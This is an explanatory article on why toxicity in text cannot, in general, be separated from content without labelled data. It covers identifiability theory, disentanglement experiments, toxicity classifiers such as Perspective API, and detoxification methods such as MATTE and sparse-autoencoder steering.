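# Can toxicity be separated from content without supervision? Identifiability limits on detoxifying language models

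## What does it mean to separate toxicity from content?

Text detoxification is the task of removing toxic language, such as insults, swearing and threats, from text while keeping everything else. Some systems rewrite people's writing, such as comments under a news article. Engineers also alter language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more) so that their output is less toxic. Both approaches assume that toxicity can be removed from a text without changing its content.

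For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to remove the offence from toxic English sentences while keeping their meaning. A typical input began "my computer is broken and my phone too!!" and ended in a question full of swearing. One rewrite reads "Both my computer and phone are broken." Another adds "So disappointed!", and a third keeps a milder question at the end. All three report both faults, which a repair desk would need to know, but they differ in how much of the exasperation they keep. The exasperation is unnecessary for a repair but would matter in a customer satisfaction survey.

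So content has to mean everything in a text that detoxification should preserve for the task, and someone has to decide what that is. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the same kind of data collection to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. It defines the task as producing a paraphrase in a neutral style that is at least as fluent as the original and keeps the meaningful content "as much as possible", which implies that some content may have to be lost.

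### A text as the product of two factors

Write x for a text, t for its toxicity and c for its content, and suppose that a function g, the generator, turns the two into the text:

x = g(t, c)

Toxicity and content are latent factors here, meaning unobserved variables that help determine what a text says and how it says it. We assume that they generate the data. Since g is deterministic, the content variable c must capture everything about the text that the toxicity variable t does not, including topic, claims and dialect.

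The generator is invertible if different pairs (t, c) always give different texts. An ideal reader could then recover both factors from the text alone. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, make the equivalent assumption for data of any kind. This is a strong assumption for language. "Great job" can be praise or mockery depending on who says it to whom, so the two words alone don't determine t.

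In this model, detoxifying a text means finding the pair (t, c) behind it, replacing t with a harmless value t₀, and writing out g(t₀, c). A machine learning system is not given g. It learns a representation of the text, which *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) describes as a latent numerical summary that encodes meaningful features. Removing an attribute then means changing or deleting the part of the representation that carries it and leaving the rest alone. Let u be the learned variable that is supposed to carry toxicity, v the learned variable that is supposed to carry content, and h the learned generator, so that x = h(u, v). Whether changing u removes toxicity and preserves content depends on how u and v relate to t and c.

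Replacing t with t₀ is an intervention, which changes one factor and leaves the mechanisms behind the other factors as they are. This differs from comparing existing polite and rude complaints. If polite customers mostly write about small faults, the two groups will differ in content as well as tone. But making a rude complaint about a broken computer polite should not change what it says is wrong with the computer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the standard notation do(t := t₀) for setting t by hand. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables directly influence which. An arrow from topic to toxicity would mean that some subjects make people ruder, and an arrow from toxicity to content would mean that angry people make different claims.

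### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it, except for harmless changes such as rescaling. Moran and Aragam illustrate non-identifiability with factor analysis, a classical statistical model in which each data point is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise.

Take two hidden factors, z₁ and z₂, independent of each other and each following the standard bell curve (a Gaussian with variance 1). Plotted against each other they form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define new factors (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. These are again independent, again Gaussian and again have variance 1. If one turns the weights to match, the new model reproduces every data point. In matrix form, with weights B, noise ε and any rotation P,

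x = Bz + ε = (BP)(Pᵀz) + ε

Suppose z₁ is the rudeness of a complaint and z₂ the severity of the fault. Each factor of the turned model blends rudeness with severity, yet the model fits as well as the true one. Collecting more complaints would not help, because both models predict the same complaints. A further restriction on the weights or on the distribution of the factors would help, as would a richer kind of data. Joshi and colleagues note that outside this simple linear case, too, unlabelled data cannot recover the latent variables without additional structure.

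u need not equal t exactly, since a toxicity scale from 0 to 100 is as good as one from 0 to 1. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal target, in which each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true factor, in any order. A weaker version, which matches whole blocks of coordinates, is enough for detoxification. One block has to match toxicity and the other has to match content, but the content block doesn't need to be split into topic, claims and dialect.

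### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues break the target into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness, which they illustrate with pictures of objects that vary in size, shape and colour. A learned variable is consistent with size if the object's size never changes while the variable stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the variable changes nothing but size. For text, u is consistent with toxicity if holding u fixed holds the true toxicity fixed, whatever else varies, and restricted to toxicity if changing u changes nothing but toxicity.

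Both definitions compare resampled texts. Let T(x) and C(x) be the true toxicity and the true content of a text, as a perfect judge would read them. For consistency, draw a value of u, then draw two values v and v′ independently from the distribution of v given that u. The variable u is consistent with toxicity if

E ‖T(h(u, v)) − T(h(u, v′))‖² = 0

where E stands for the average over all such draws. For restrictiveness, draw v first and then two values u and u′ given that v. The variable u is restricted to toxicity if

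E ‖C(h(u, v)) − C(h(u′, v))‖² = 0

A learned variable that has both properties is disentangled. If the system also reproduces the distribution of the data, then t is an invertible function of u alone, and c is an invertible function of v alone. This is again the block version of identifiability. Because the draws are conditional, the definitions still apply when toxicity and content are correlated, as they surely are in complaints.

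A shrunken version of the complaint shows how the two properties come apart. Let the tone be rude (1) or polite (0) and let the only content be whether the computer is broken (1) or working (0), with all four combinations equally common. Two systems encode the same four texts with different pairs (u, v):

| Text | Tone t | Content c | System A (u, v) | System B (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My damn computer is still broken. | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
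| My damn computer is working again. | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| My computer is still broken. | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| My computer is working again. | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In system A, u is the tone, so holding u fixed holds the tone fixed and u is consistent. Detoxifying the first text by switching u from 1 to 0 while v stays at 0 gives "My computer is working again." This removes the complaint along with the swearing. The restrictiveness average is 1/2, because two independent draws of u differ half the time and the content flips whenever they do.

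System B has the opposite fault. With v fixed, switching u changes the tone but not the state of the computer, so u is restricted to toxicity. However, u = 0 gives rude texts about broken computers and polite texts about working ones. An operator who saw that u = 0 gives polite texts about working computers, and so set u to 0 everywhere, would make every complaint rude. The consistency average is 1/2.

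System A would pass a test that checks only tone, and system B would pass one that checks only content. The distinction also matters for training data because toxicity labels alone guarantee only consistency.

### Is toxicity a separate factor at all?

Discussions of detoxification often conflate whether toxicity is a separate factor, whether the data can identify it, and whether a given algorithm finds it. Joshi and colleagues state that identifiability concerns what the evidence can recover, not which entities exist. In their example of sentiment and topic, a method that learns from pairs of differing texts can recover each concept if the pairs vary it separately. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method recovers a quantity that reflects neither one on its own, even though they are still separate factors.

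An algorithm can also fail when a clean rewrite clearly exists. Logacheva and colleagues describe a message that opens with an obscenity and continues "i wont do what you tell me". ParaGeDi, a detoxification system from 2021, turned the second half into "I'll do what you say". A model they trained on human rewrites dropped the obscenity and kept the refusal.

Threats raise a more basic doubt, which is whether some content has a non-toxic version at all. "Pay me by Friday or I will burn your shop down" contains no swearing or insult, and it remains a threat when reworded politely ("I should be grateful for payment by Friday, as I would otherwise have to burn down your shop"). "Please pay me by Friday" is harmless, but it leaves out the threat, which is what the shopkeeper and the police most need to know about. Because the harm is in the message itself, this content occurs only with high toxicity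 in the model, and the text g(t₀, c) that detoxification is supposed to produce does not exist. Better data would not supply it. The restrictiveness formula holds trivially in this case, because every draw of the true toxicity given this content returns the same value. Resampling therefore changes nothing, and the formula is satisfied even though toxicity has not been separated from content.

Practitioners do ask for the impossible text. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) tells a language model to remove threats and intimidation while preserving the original meaning. One of its worked examples starts with a sentence accusing the Catholic church of welcoming rapists more readily than married homosexuals and ends with "The church is full of unrighteous people", which no longer makes that accusation.

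Many insults, like threats, are offensive in content as well as form, so removing the offense changes the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", and they let workers mark such sentences with the option "Removing the offense will change the meaning". Of 21,000 input sentences, 12,610 ended up with an acceptable rewrite. The rate varied widely by source, with 4,947 of 7,000 sentences from Reddit but only 3,054 of 7,000 from a collection of toxic comments released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The rest can't all be counted as inseparable, because workers also skipped texts that were meaningless or not toxic, and the researchers threw out poor paraphrases. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) repeated the exercise with a language model as the rewriter, and some sentences still had no rewrite after a second, more detailed prompt. This is even weaker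 evidence of inseparability, because the model was refusing to answer, and a refusal may reflect its safety training more than the sentence.

How often toxicity can be separated from content depends on what one counts as toxicity. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) count only vulgar or profane language and allow the underlying message to be toxic or neutral. Under that definition, a vulgar German remark about the past year becomes "Was für ein schlechtes Jahr" ("What a bad year") and loses little of its meaning. Even so, they judged only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences and 1,007 of 2,328 Hindi ones possible to detoxify. A definition that also covers threats and contempt includes more texts in which toxicity and content cannot vary separately. It seems best to treat separability as depending on both the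 definition and the set of texts, and to expect it to hold for some texts and fail for others.

### Toxicity scores

Nobody observes t, so researchers substitute people's ratings of texts, or scores from a classifier, a program that has learned from such ratings. For most of the past decade the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective API's last day of service. Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard are possible replacements. They use a definition of harmful text from a written policy supplied at the time of use, so whoever writes the policy decides what t means.

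A score is a proxy for t. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts from the language model GPT-2. That agreement is respectable, but the disagreements are systematic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to annotators require only one of these criteria. The classifier also receives the text without its speaker, target or context.

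Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that were half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.5 means even odds in such a balanced set, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 5% in a corpus where 5% of texts are toxic.

A text's toxicity score can change even when the text does not. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

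For the separation problem, the worst defect of a toxicity score is that it responds to content. If s(x) is the score of a text x, then s(g(t, c)) can rise when the content c changes and the toxicity t does not. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. A system that learns to lower s can therefore improve its result by deleting "gay", which removes content from a sentence that was not toxic.

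## Why can unlabelled text not show which factor is toxicity?

Many different pairs of independent latent variables (u, v) reproduce the same comments equally well, and most of those pairs mix toxicity with content. An engineer who trains a model to reproduce millions of comments from two such variables may therefore find that neither carries toxicity alone. This limits unsupervised learning, in which the model receives texts but no ratings. Learning without ratings would be convenient because toxicity scores respond to content.

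The four complaints about a broken or working computer can be assigned the codes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in 24 ways. Because all four texts are equally common, u and v behave like two independent coin tosses under every assignment, and every assignment reproduces the data exactly. The texts alone therefore cannot show which variable, if either, is toxicity. In eight of the 24 assignments, one variable records the tone and the other records the state of the computer. In the other 16, one of the variables records only whether the two go together (rude with broken, polite with working). Systems A and B are both among these 16.

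### Intensity and restraint

The factor analysis example shows what such mixing does to a text when the factors vary by degrees. Write t for the rudeness of a complaint and c for the severity of its fault, again as independent standard normal variables, so that 2 means two standard deviations above average. The turned factors are then

t′ = (t + c)/√2 and c′ = (c − t)/√2

We might call t′ intensity, because it is high for rude complaints about serious faults, and c′ restraint, because it is high for polite complaints about serious faults. Intensity and restraint fit the data as well as rudeness and severity do, even if the generator g is nonlinear, because we can compute t = (t′ − c′)/√2 and c = (t′ + c′)/√2 and then apply g to t and c.

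Now take a very rude complaint about a fairly serious fault, with t = 2 and c = 1. Its intensity is 2.12 and its restraint is −0.71. Suppose that a system has learned intensity and restraint, and that its operator takes intensity for toxicity and sets it to 0:

| Version of the complaint | Rudeness t | Severity c | Intensity t′ | Restraint c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
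| Rudeness set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Intensity set to 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.71 |

The edited complaint is still ruder than average, but the fault has gone from more serious than average to less serious. Intensity fails both of Shu and colleagues' tests, averaging 1 for consistency and 1 for restrictiveness, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible value.

Each pair of factors can be written as a blend of the other. Intensity and restraint are blends of rudeness and severity, but rudeness is also intensity minus restraint, and severity is intensity plus restraint (both rescaled). Nothing in the texts shows which pair is the simple one. A preference for rudeness and severity is therefore an inductive bias, and it has to come from the model or the training method.

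### The older result on independent components

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis and solved it for some data. Independent component analysis recovers independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that it works for linear mixtures because non-Gaussian factors lack the rotational symmetry of Gaussian ones. For example, two independent factors that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle. The rotated coordinates are no longer independent, so a method that looks for independent factors can reject them.

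This works only if the generator is linear, meaning that each measured feature of a text is a weighted sum of the factors. Language is rarely so simple, since the word "great" can make one sentence friendlier and another more sarcastic. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that infinitely many solutions always exist if the generator can be any function.

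The argument goes back to a construction that Darmois gave in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. Suppose that two numbers describe each complaint, its share of capital letters x₁ and its length x₂. For a complaint with values ξ₁ and ξ₂, define

z = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

Among complaints with the same share of capitals, z is the proportion that are shorter than this one. A complaint of median length for its share of capitals has z = 0.5. Within every group of equally capitalised complaints, z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and z determine both original numbers.

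If independence is the only test, the share of capital letters qualifies as one of the hidden factors behind the complaints. By the same argument, so does length, and so does almost any smooth blend of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd. Knowing how the true factors are distributed would not help, because one can stretch the scales of the false factors until their distributions match those of the true factors.

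### The theorem of 2019

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 concerns latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) with d > 1, whose distribution P has a density of the form

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

This is a factorised prior, which means that the factors are independent. Under this assumption there is an infinite family of bijective functions f, from the set of values that z can take (its support) to itself, with two properties:

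- ∂fᵢ(w)/∂wⱼ ≠ 0 for almost every w and for all i and j
- P(z ≤ w) = P(f(z) ≤ w) for every w in the support

A bijective function loses no information, because one can always recover z from f(z). The condition on the derivatives means every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means z and f(z) have the same distribution.

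The proof constructs f in four steps. Our example is a complaint with rudeness 0.9 and severity 0.7, where both factors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which turns any continuous distribution into an even spread between 0 and 1. The example keeps the values 0.9 and 0.7.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. This gives 1.28 and 0.52.
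3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The 45-degree turn gives 1.28 and −0.54.
4. Undo the conversion to normal values and then the conversion to percentiles. The example ends at 0.90 and 0.30.

Only the third step mixes the factors, since the others transform each coordinate separately. The variables stay independent through that step because rotating independent standard normals doesn't change their joint distribution. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

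If an operator now lowers the learned "toxicity" of this complaint from 0.90 to 0.10 and leaves the other learned variable at 0.30, running the steps backwards gives a true rudeness of 0.30 and a true severity of 0.10. Proper detoxification to the same level would have lowered rudeness to 0.10 and left severity at 0.70. Instead, a fault that was worse than 70% of the others is now milder than 90% of them. The factors in this example fill a square, which linear methods could handle, so using factors that don't follow a bell curve does not help once the generator can be nonlinear.

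For detoxification, this means that for any generator h that produces texts from z, a second generator that first undoes f and then applies h produces the same texts from f(z), with the same frequencies. A representation that matches z perfectly is entangled with f(z). An unsupervised method receives the same texts whichever generator is the true one, so it returns the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

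More unlabelled text would not solve this problem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with supervised learning, where even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples converges on the right answer as it gets more labelled data. The problem remains even though detoxification only has to separate toxicity from content as a block, because the matrix has no zero entries and so the false toxicity variable responds to every coordinate of the content.

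### What happened when researchers tried it

The theorem doesn't show how existing methods behave on real data sets, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment on pictures, which is now seven years old. They tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the input from them. Each method adds a penalty meant to push the latent variables towards separate factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training) for each setting. They knew the true factors of every picture, so they could grade each model with six measures of disentanglement.

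The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the grades on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Runs with a poor setting often beat runs with a good one because of the seed.

Someone without labels needs another way to recognise a lucky run, but quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the grades. Settings that had worked well on one data set did little better than chance on another. When the researchers chose a setting by its grade and trained a model with a new seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and measure, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when the measure changed as well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended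 the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

None of this is direct evidence about text. But an engineer with a collection of comments is in a worse position than these researchers were, because nobody has a record of the true factors behind a comment to check results against.

More recent experiments help explain the mixed results. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained 720 invertible networks on synthetic data with known factors. All the networks fitted the data about equally well, but those without a constraint on the generator consistently failed to recover the factors, as expected from Theorem 1. Those with a suitable constraint often recovered them almost perfectly.

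Simon and colleagues also argue that variational autoencoders sometimes succeed because a simplification in their design happens to push them towards the same constraint. When they removed only this simplification, the average score on one measure of disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a data set of pictures of three-dimensional shapes. This suggests that the earlier successes depended on an inductive bias that few people had noticed and that happened to suit simple pictures.

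Getting the same representation each time a model is retrained does not show that one of its factors is toxicity. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same one each time, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the factors that generated the data. Ten runs could all return intensity and restraint, agreeing perfectly with one another, and still be wrong about toxicity.

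Nelson and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues which implies that a GPT-style model, trained perfectly on unlimited data, would always learn the same representation in its last layer before the output, up to an unknown linear transformation. A 45-degree rotation is a linear transformation, so this result still allows any amount of mixing between toxicity and content.

### Limits of the theorem

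Theorem 1 is about arbitrary generators. Locatello and colleagues note that unsupervised disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias could exploit. The model needs a bias that leads it to a particular solution, and the data need matching structure so that this solution is the true one. A model biased towards treating swearing as a separate factor would do well on a forum where toxicity consists of swearing. On a forum where people are contemptuous in clean language, the same model would separate the wrong factor, and its fit to the data would not reveal the error.

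Several papers propose structural assumptions that restore identifiability, including *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and one by Simon and colleagues. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. I read it as consistent with Theorem 1, because it adds an assumption that the theorem does not make. For independent factors, it also allows at most one to be Gaussian, so it would not cover the example of intensity and restraint.

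The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, which toxicity and content are not. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors but do not prove it. The extension is easy for Gaussian factors: one can transform the correlated pair into an independent one, rotate the axes, and transform back. The new pair has the same joint distribution, including the correlation, but mixes the original factors. In general, dependence makes the factors harder to identify, because a method can no longer reject a candidate pair for being correlated. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be recorded as two distances along the sides of the field or as a distance and an angle from a fixed point. Without an assumption such as independence, there is no principled reason to call either description the true one.

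Finally, the factors must have a density, which excludes discrete ones, and here independence can sometimes be enough. Suppose that 30% of complaints are rude and that, independently of this, 60% concern a broken computer. The four texts then have different frequencies:

| | Broken | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | 18% | 12% |
| Polite | 42% | 28% |

Two variables with two values each are independent only if the products along the two diagonals of such a table are equal. They are equal here, since 18 × 28 = 12 × 42, but not for any of the 16 mixed codes. An unsupervised method that required its factors to be independent would therefore find the right ones. But this works only if tone is exactly independent of the state of the computer, and people with broken computers are presumably ruder than people with working ones.

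### Recovered factors have no names

Even if the structure of the data is favourable and a method recovers the factors perfectly, it returns them in no particular order and without indicating which end of each scale is which. Hyvärinen and colleagues list both ambiguities as basic limits of nonlinear independent component analysis. Nelson and colleagues regard them as generally impossible to resolve, because latent variables have no natural order or direction. They give the example of an object's horizontal position, which a model could record from left to right or from right to left.

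The eight correct codes for the four complaints differ in exactly these ways. In four of them, u is the tone, and 0 means polite in two codes and rude in the other two. In the remaining four, u is the state of the computer, and 0 means working in two codes and broken in the other two. An engineer who set u to 0 everywhere without checking what it meant would be equally likely to make every text polite, make every text rude, report every computer as working or report every computer as broken.

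A small amount of supervision would prevent this. If someone marks the two texts that contain "damn" as rude, only one variable takes the same value for both, so that variable must be tone. With ten latent variables, the number in Locatello and colleagues' experiment, there are ten candidates with two directions each. A person could probably choose among them by reading a few texts from both ends of each scale. This is far less work than rating thousands of comments, but it is still labelling, and so few labels are enough only because the factors are already separated. By contrast, someone who reads texts from both ends of the intensity scale will find rude complaints at one end and polite ones at the other, and may well label it toxicity.

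For real comments, the choice is also partly a matter of policy. Even a perfect method might return swearing, contempt, threats and dialect as separate factors, none of which corresponds to toxicity as a whole. Someone would then have to decide which to remove. A forum that tolerates swearing but bans contempt would choose differently from a children's website, even if both started from the same factors.

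## Can assumptions about the structure of language replace labels?

The impossibility theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real comments are produced by a process that is far from arbitrary. A swear word usually occupies one spot in a sentence, while the sentence's topic affects most of the other words. If toxicity always affected so few words, a system could use that pattern to find it in unlabelled text, and nobody would have to rate comments. This provably works for some kinds of text. However, the proof's assumptions fit swearing much better than contempt, and the systems researchers have built on such ideas still used labels somewhere.

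### Style that touches few words

Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* that unlabelled text can identify content and style if style affects fewer parts of the text than content does and their effects do not fully overlap. Style here means an attribute, such as sentiment or tense, that someone wants to change while keeping the rest. In detoxification it would be toxicity, so the style variables are written t₁, t₂, … below, and the content variables c₁, c₂, …. Content and style may depend on each other, as when reviewers call food "tasty" and films "thrilling".

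The text x is a long list of numbers, because each word enters the model as a vector. Write G(cᵢ) for the set of numbers in x that change, in at least some texts, when cᵢ changes, and |G(cᵢ)| for the size of that set. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The generator g is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
2. The influence of each variable on the text varies enough from one text to another.
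3. Every content variable affects more of the text than every style variable: |G(cᵢ)| > |G(tⱼ)| for all i and j.
4. No influence contains another: |G(cᵢ) ∩ G(tⱼ)| is smaller than both |G(cᵢ)| and |G(tⱼ)| for all i and j.

The method considers only models that reproduce the distribution of the texts exactly and have the right number of variables of each kind. With hats for learned quantities, its first objective is to minimise the total reach of the learned style variables,

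Σⱼ |Ĝ(t̂ⱼ)|

Under the first three assumptions, the learned content is then an invertible function of the true content. The second objective is to minimise the total overlap as well,

Σᵢ Σⱼ |Ĝ(ĉᵢ) ∩ Ĝ(t̂ⱼ)|

With the fourth assumption, the learned style is then an invertible function of the true style.

Suppose that four numbers, x₁ to x₄, describe a complaint. The severity of the fault affects x₁, x₂ and x₃, and rudeness affects x₃ and x₄. The table compares these true factors with two false pairs that reproduce the same complaints:

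| Learned style | Learned content | Style affects | Content affects | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | Severity | x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 |
| Intensity | Restraint | all four | all four | 4 |
| Rudeness + severity | Severity | x₃, x₄ | all four | 2 |

The first objective rejects intensity and restraint because intensity affects four numbers and rudeness affects only two. It does not reject the pair in the bottom row. If severity stays fixed, changing the sum of rudeness and severity changes only rudeness, so the sum is restricted to toxicity. But the sum is not consistent, because setting it to 0 makes rudeness equal to minus severity. A complaint about a trivial fault (severity −2) then becomes very rude (rudeness 2). The second objective rejects this pair because its variables overlap in two numbers, while the true factors overlap in one.

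The general proof works the same way. If a learned style variable carried some content, changing it would affect every number that this content affects. By assumption 3, those are more numbers than a true style variable affects, so the total would exceed the minimum. Assumption 2 rules out coincidences in which two influences on the same number always cancel, making a false pair look sparser than it is. In Shu and colleagues' terms, the first objective ensures restrictiveness and the second adds consistency.

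### Results on reviews

Yan and colleagues built both objectives into a variational autoencoder called MATTE. A count is hard to minimise in training, so MATTE instead penalises the strength of the style variables' influence. It also penalises the influence of content on the outputs that style affects most and content affects least. They trained it on about 1.35 million texts from four sources and used it to reverse the sentiment of new sentences.

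A classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed. BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 100, showed how much of the original sentence survived. The combined score is a geometric mean of BLEU and the classifier's probability for the desired sentiment. B-GST, an older system that learns from sentiment labels, served as a reference:

| Source of texts | MATTE: sentiment reversed | MATTE: BLEU | MATTE: combined | Best other method without labels: combined | B-GST: sentiment reversed | B-GST: combined |
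|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 32.4% | 45.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 36.2% | 32.1 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 34.3% | 50.1 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 82.0% | 35.4 |
| Amazon (products) | 34.5% | 52.3 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 60.5% | 47.7 |
| Yahoo (news) | 38.5% | 42.4 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 84.3% | 38.7 |

MATTE had the best combined score among the methods without labels, but it failed to reverse the sentiment of more than 60% of the sentences. It turned "This guy is an awful actor" into "This guy is an amazing actor!", as the theory predicts. But it also turned "I had it a long time now and I still love it" into "I had it a long time now and I never played it", which makes a new claim. Three human raters gave it 1.99 out of 5 for changing the sentiment and 2.91 for preserving the meaning. They ranked it best more often than Optimus, a competing method, although they rated Optimus higher for preserving the meaning,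 at 3.79.

Adding the two objectives one at a time gave mixed evidence for the theory. On restaurant reviews, the first raised BLEU from 49.0 to 56.3 but cut the share of reversed sentences from 22.1% to 13.2%. The higher BLEU does not necessarily mean better separation, since a system that copies its input gets a perfect BLEU. With both objectives, MATTE reversed 33.7% of sentences at a BLEU of 49.1, which is more reversals than with neither objective and about as much wording preserved. However, the combined score fell from 25.98 to 25.81. On film reviews, all three measures improved.

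MATTE also needed labels after training. Yan and colleagues averaged the style variables of 100 sentences labelled positive to find out which values meant positive sentiment. They also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty by the combined score, which depends on a classifier trained on labelled reviews. The first use matters less because it only names a factor. The second is more awkward for a method without labels, because the penalty strength affects how well the factors separate.

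### Does toxicity touch few words?

Yan and colleagues tested MATTE on sentiment and tense, not on toxicity, but their assumptions are plausible for simple swearing. In "My damn computer is still broken", the tone determines whether "damn" appears, and the content determines nearly everything else.

Contempt often isn't confined to particular words. "Perhaps ask a grown-up to read the manual to you next time" contains no offensive word, and a respectful version ("The manual explains this on page 4") has little in common with it except that both mention the manual. Toxicity then affects about as much of the sentence as the topic does, which violates assumption 3. The same happens with implicit hate when a whole sentence insinuates something about a group without using a slur.

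Assumption 3 is also stricter than it looks, because it must hold for every pair of variables. Content includes details such as whether the laptop or the phone is broken, which may affect only one word. If toxicity affects the whole sentence, a system that treats the variable affecting the fewest words as the style will mistake the device for the style. An operator who used it to detoxify a contemptuous message about a laptop could get back an equally contemptuous message about a phone.

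Slurs can break assumption 4. A slur names a group and expresses hostility to it in the same word, so every part of the text that the hostility affects may also depend on the choice of group. A blend of hostility and group would then overlap with content no more than hostility alone does, and the second objective could not rule it out. The assumptions are therefore most plausible for toxicity that a short list of swear words could already handle.

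### Texts that form clusters

An assumption about the latent variables might avoid these problems, since it does not depend on where toxicity appears in a sentence. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture, meaning that they form an unknown number of bell-shaped clusters. Comments might form clusters such as polite questions, angry complaints and advertisements. The paper also assumes that the generator is piecewise affine, or made up of linear pieces, as many standard neural networks are. It claims to be the first to prove that both the latent variables and the generator are identifiable without labels or weaker forms of supervision.

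But these two assumptions still allow the rotation from the factor analysis example. Rotated Gaussian clusters are still Gaussian clusters, and a generator that first undoes the rotation is still piecewise affine. Separating toxicity from content would require a further assumption about how the clusters lie relative to the axes.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Much recent work looks for structure inside language models, in their activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation a, it computes

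z = σ(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂z + b₂

Here z lists how active each feature is and has many more entries than a. The function σ, often with a penalty during training, keeps most of these entries at zero. Training brings the reconstruction â close to a. Each column of the matrix W₂ is the direction one feature adds to the activation. If one of these directions represented toxicity, an engineer could remove it and leave the others alone.

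*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi et al., 2025) tried this on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders trained by others. To find toxic features, the researchers wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, then selected features in two ways, by how strongly they responded and by how many of the terms they responded to. They read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight per layer for each method.

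Nobody had to rate comments for this, but choosing the terms and judging the descriptions are both forms of labelling. The search also covered only words the researchers already considered toxic. They acknowledge that it may miss features for toxicity that is unclear or depends on context.

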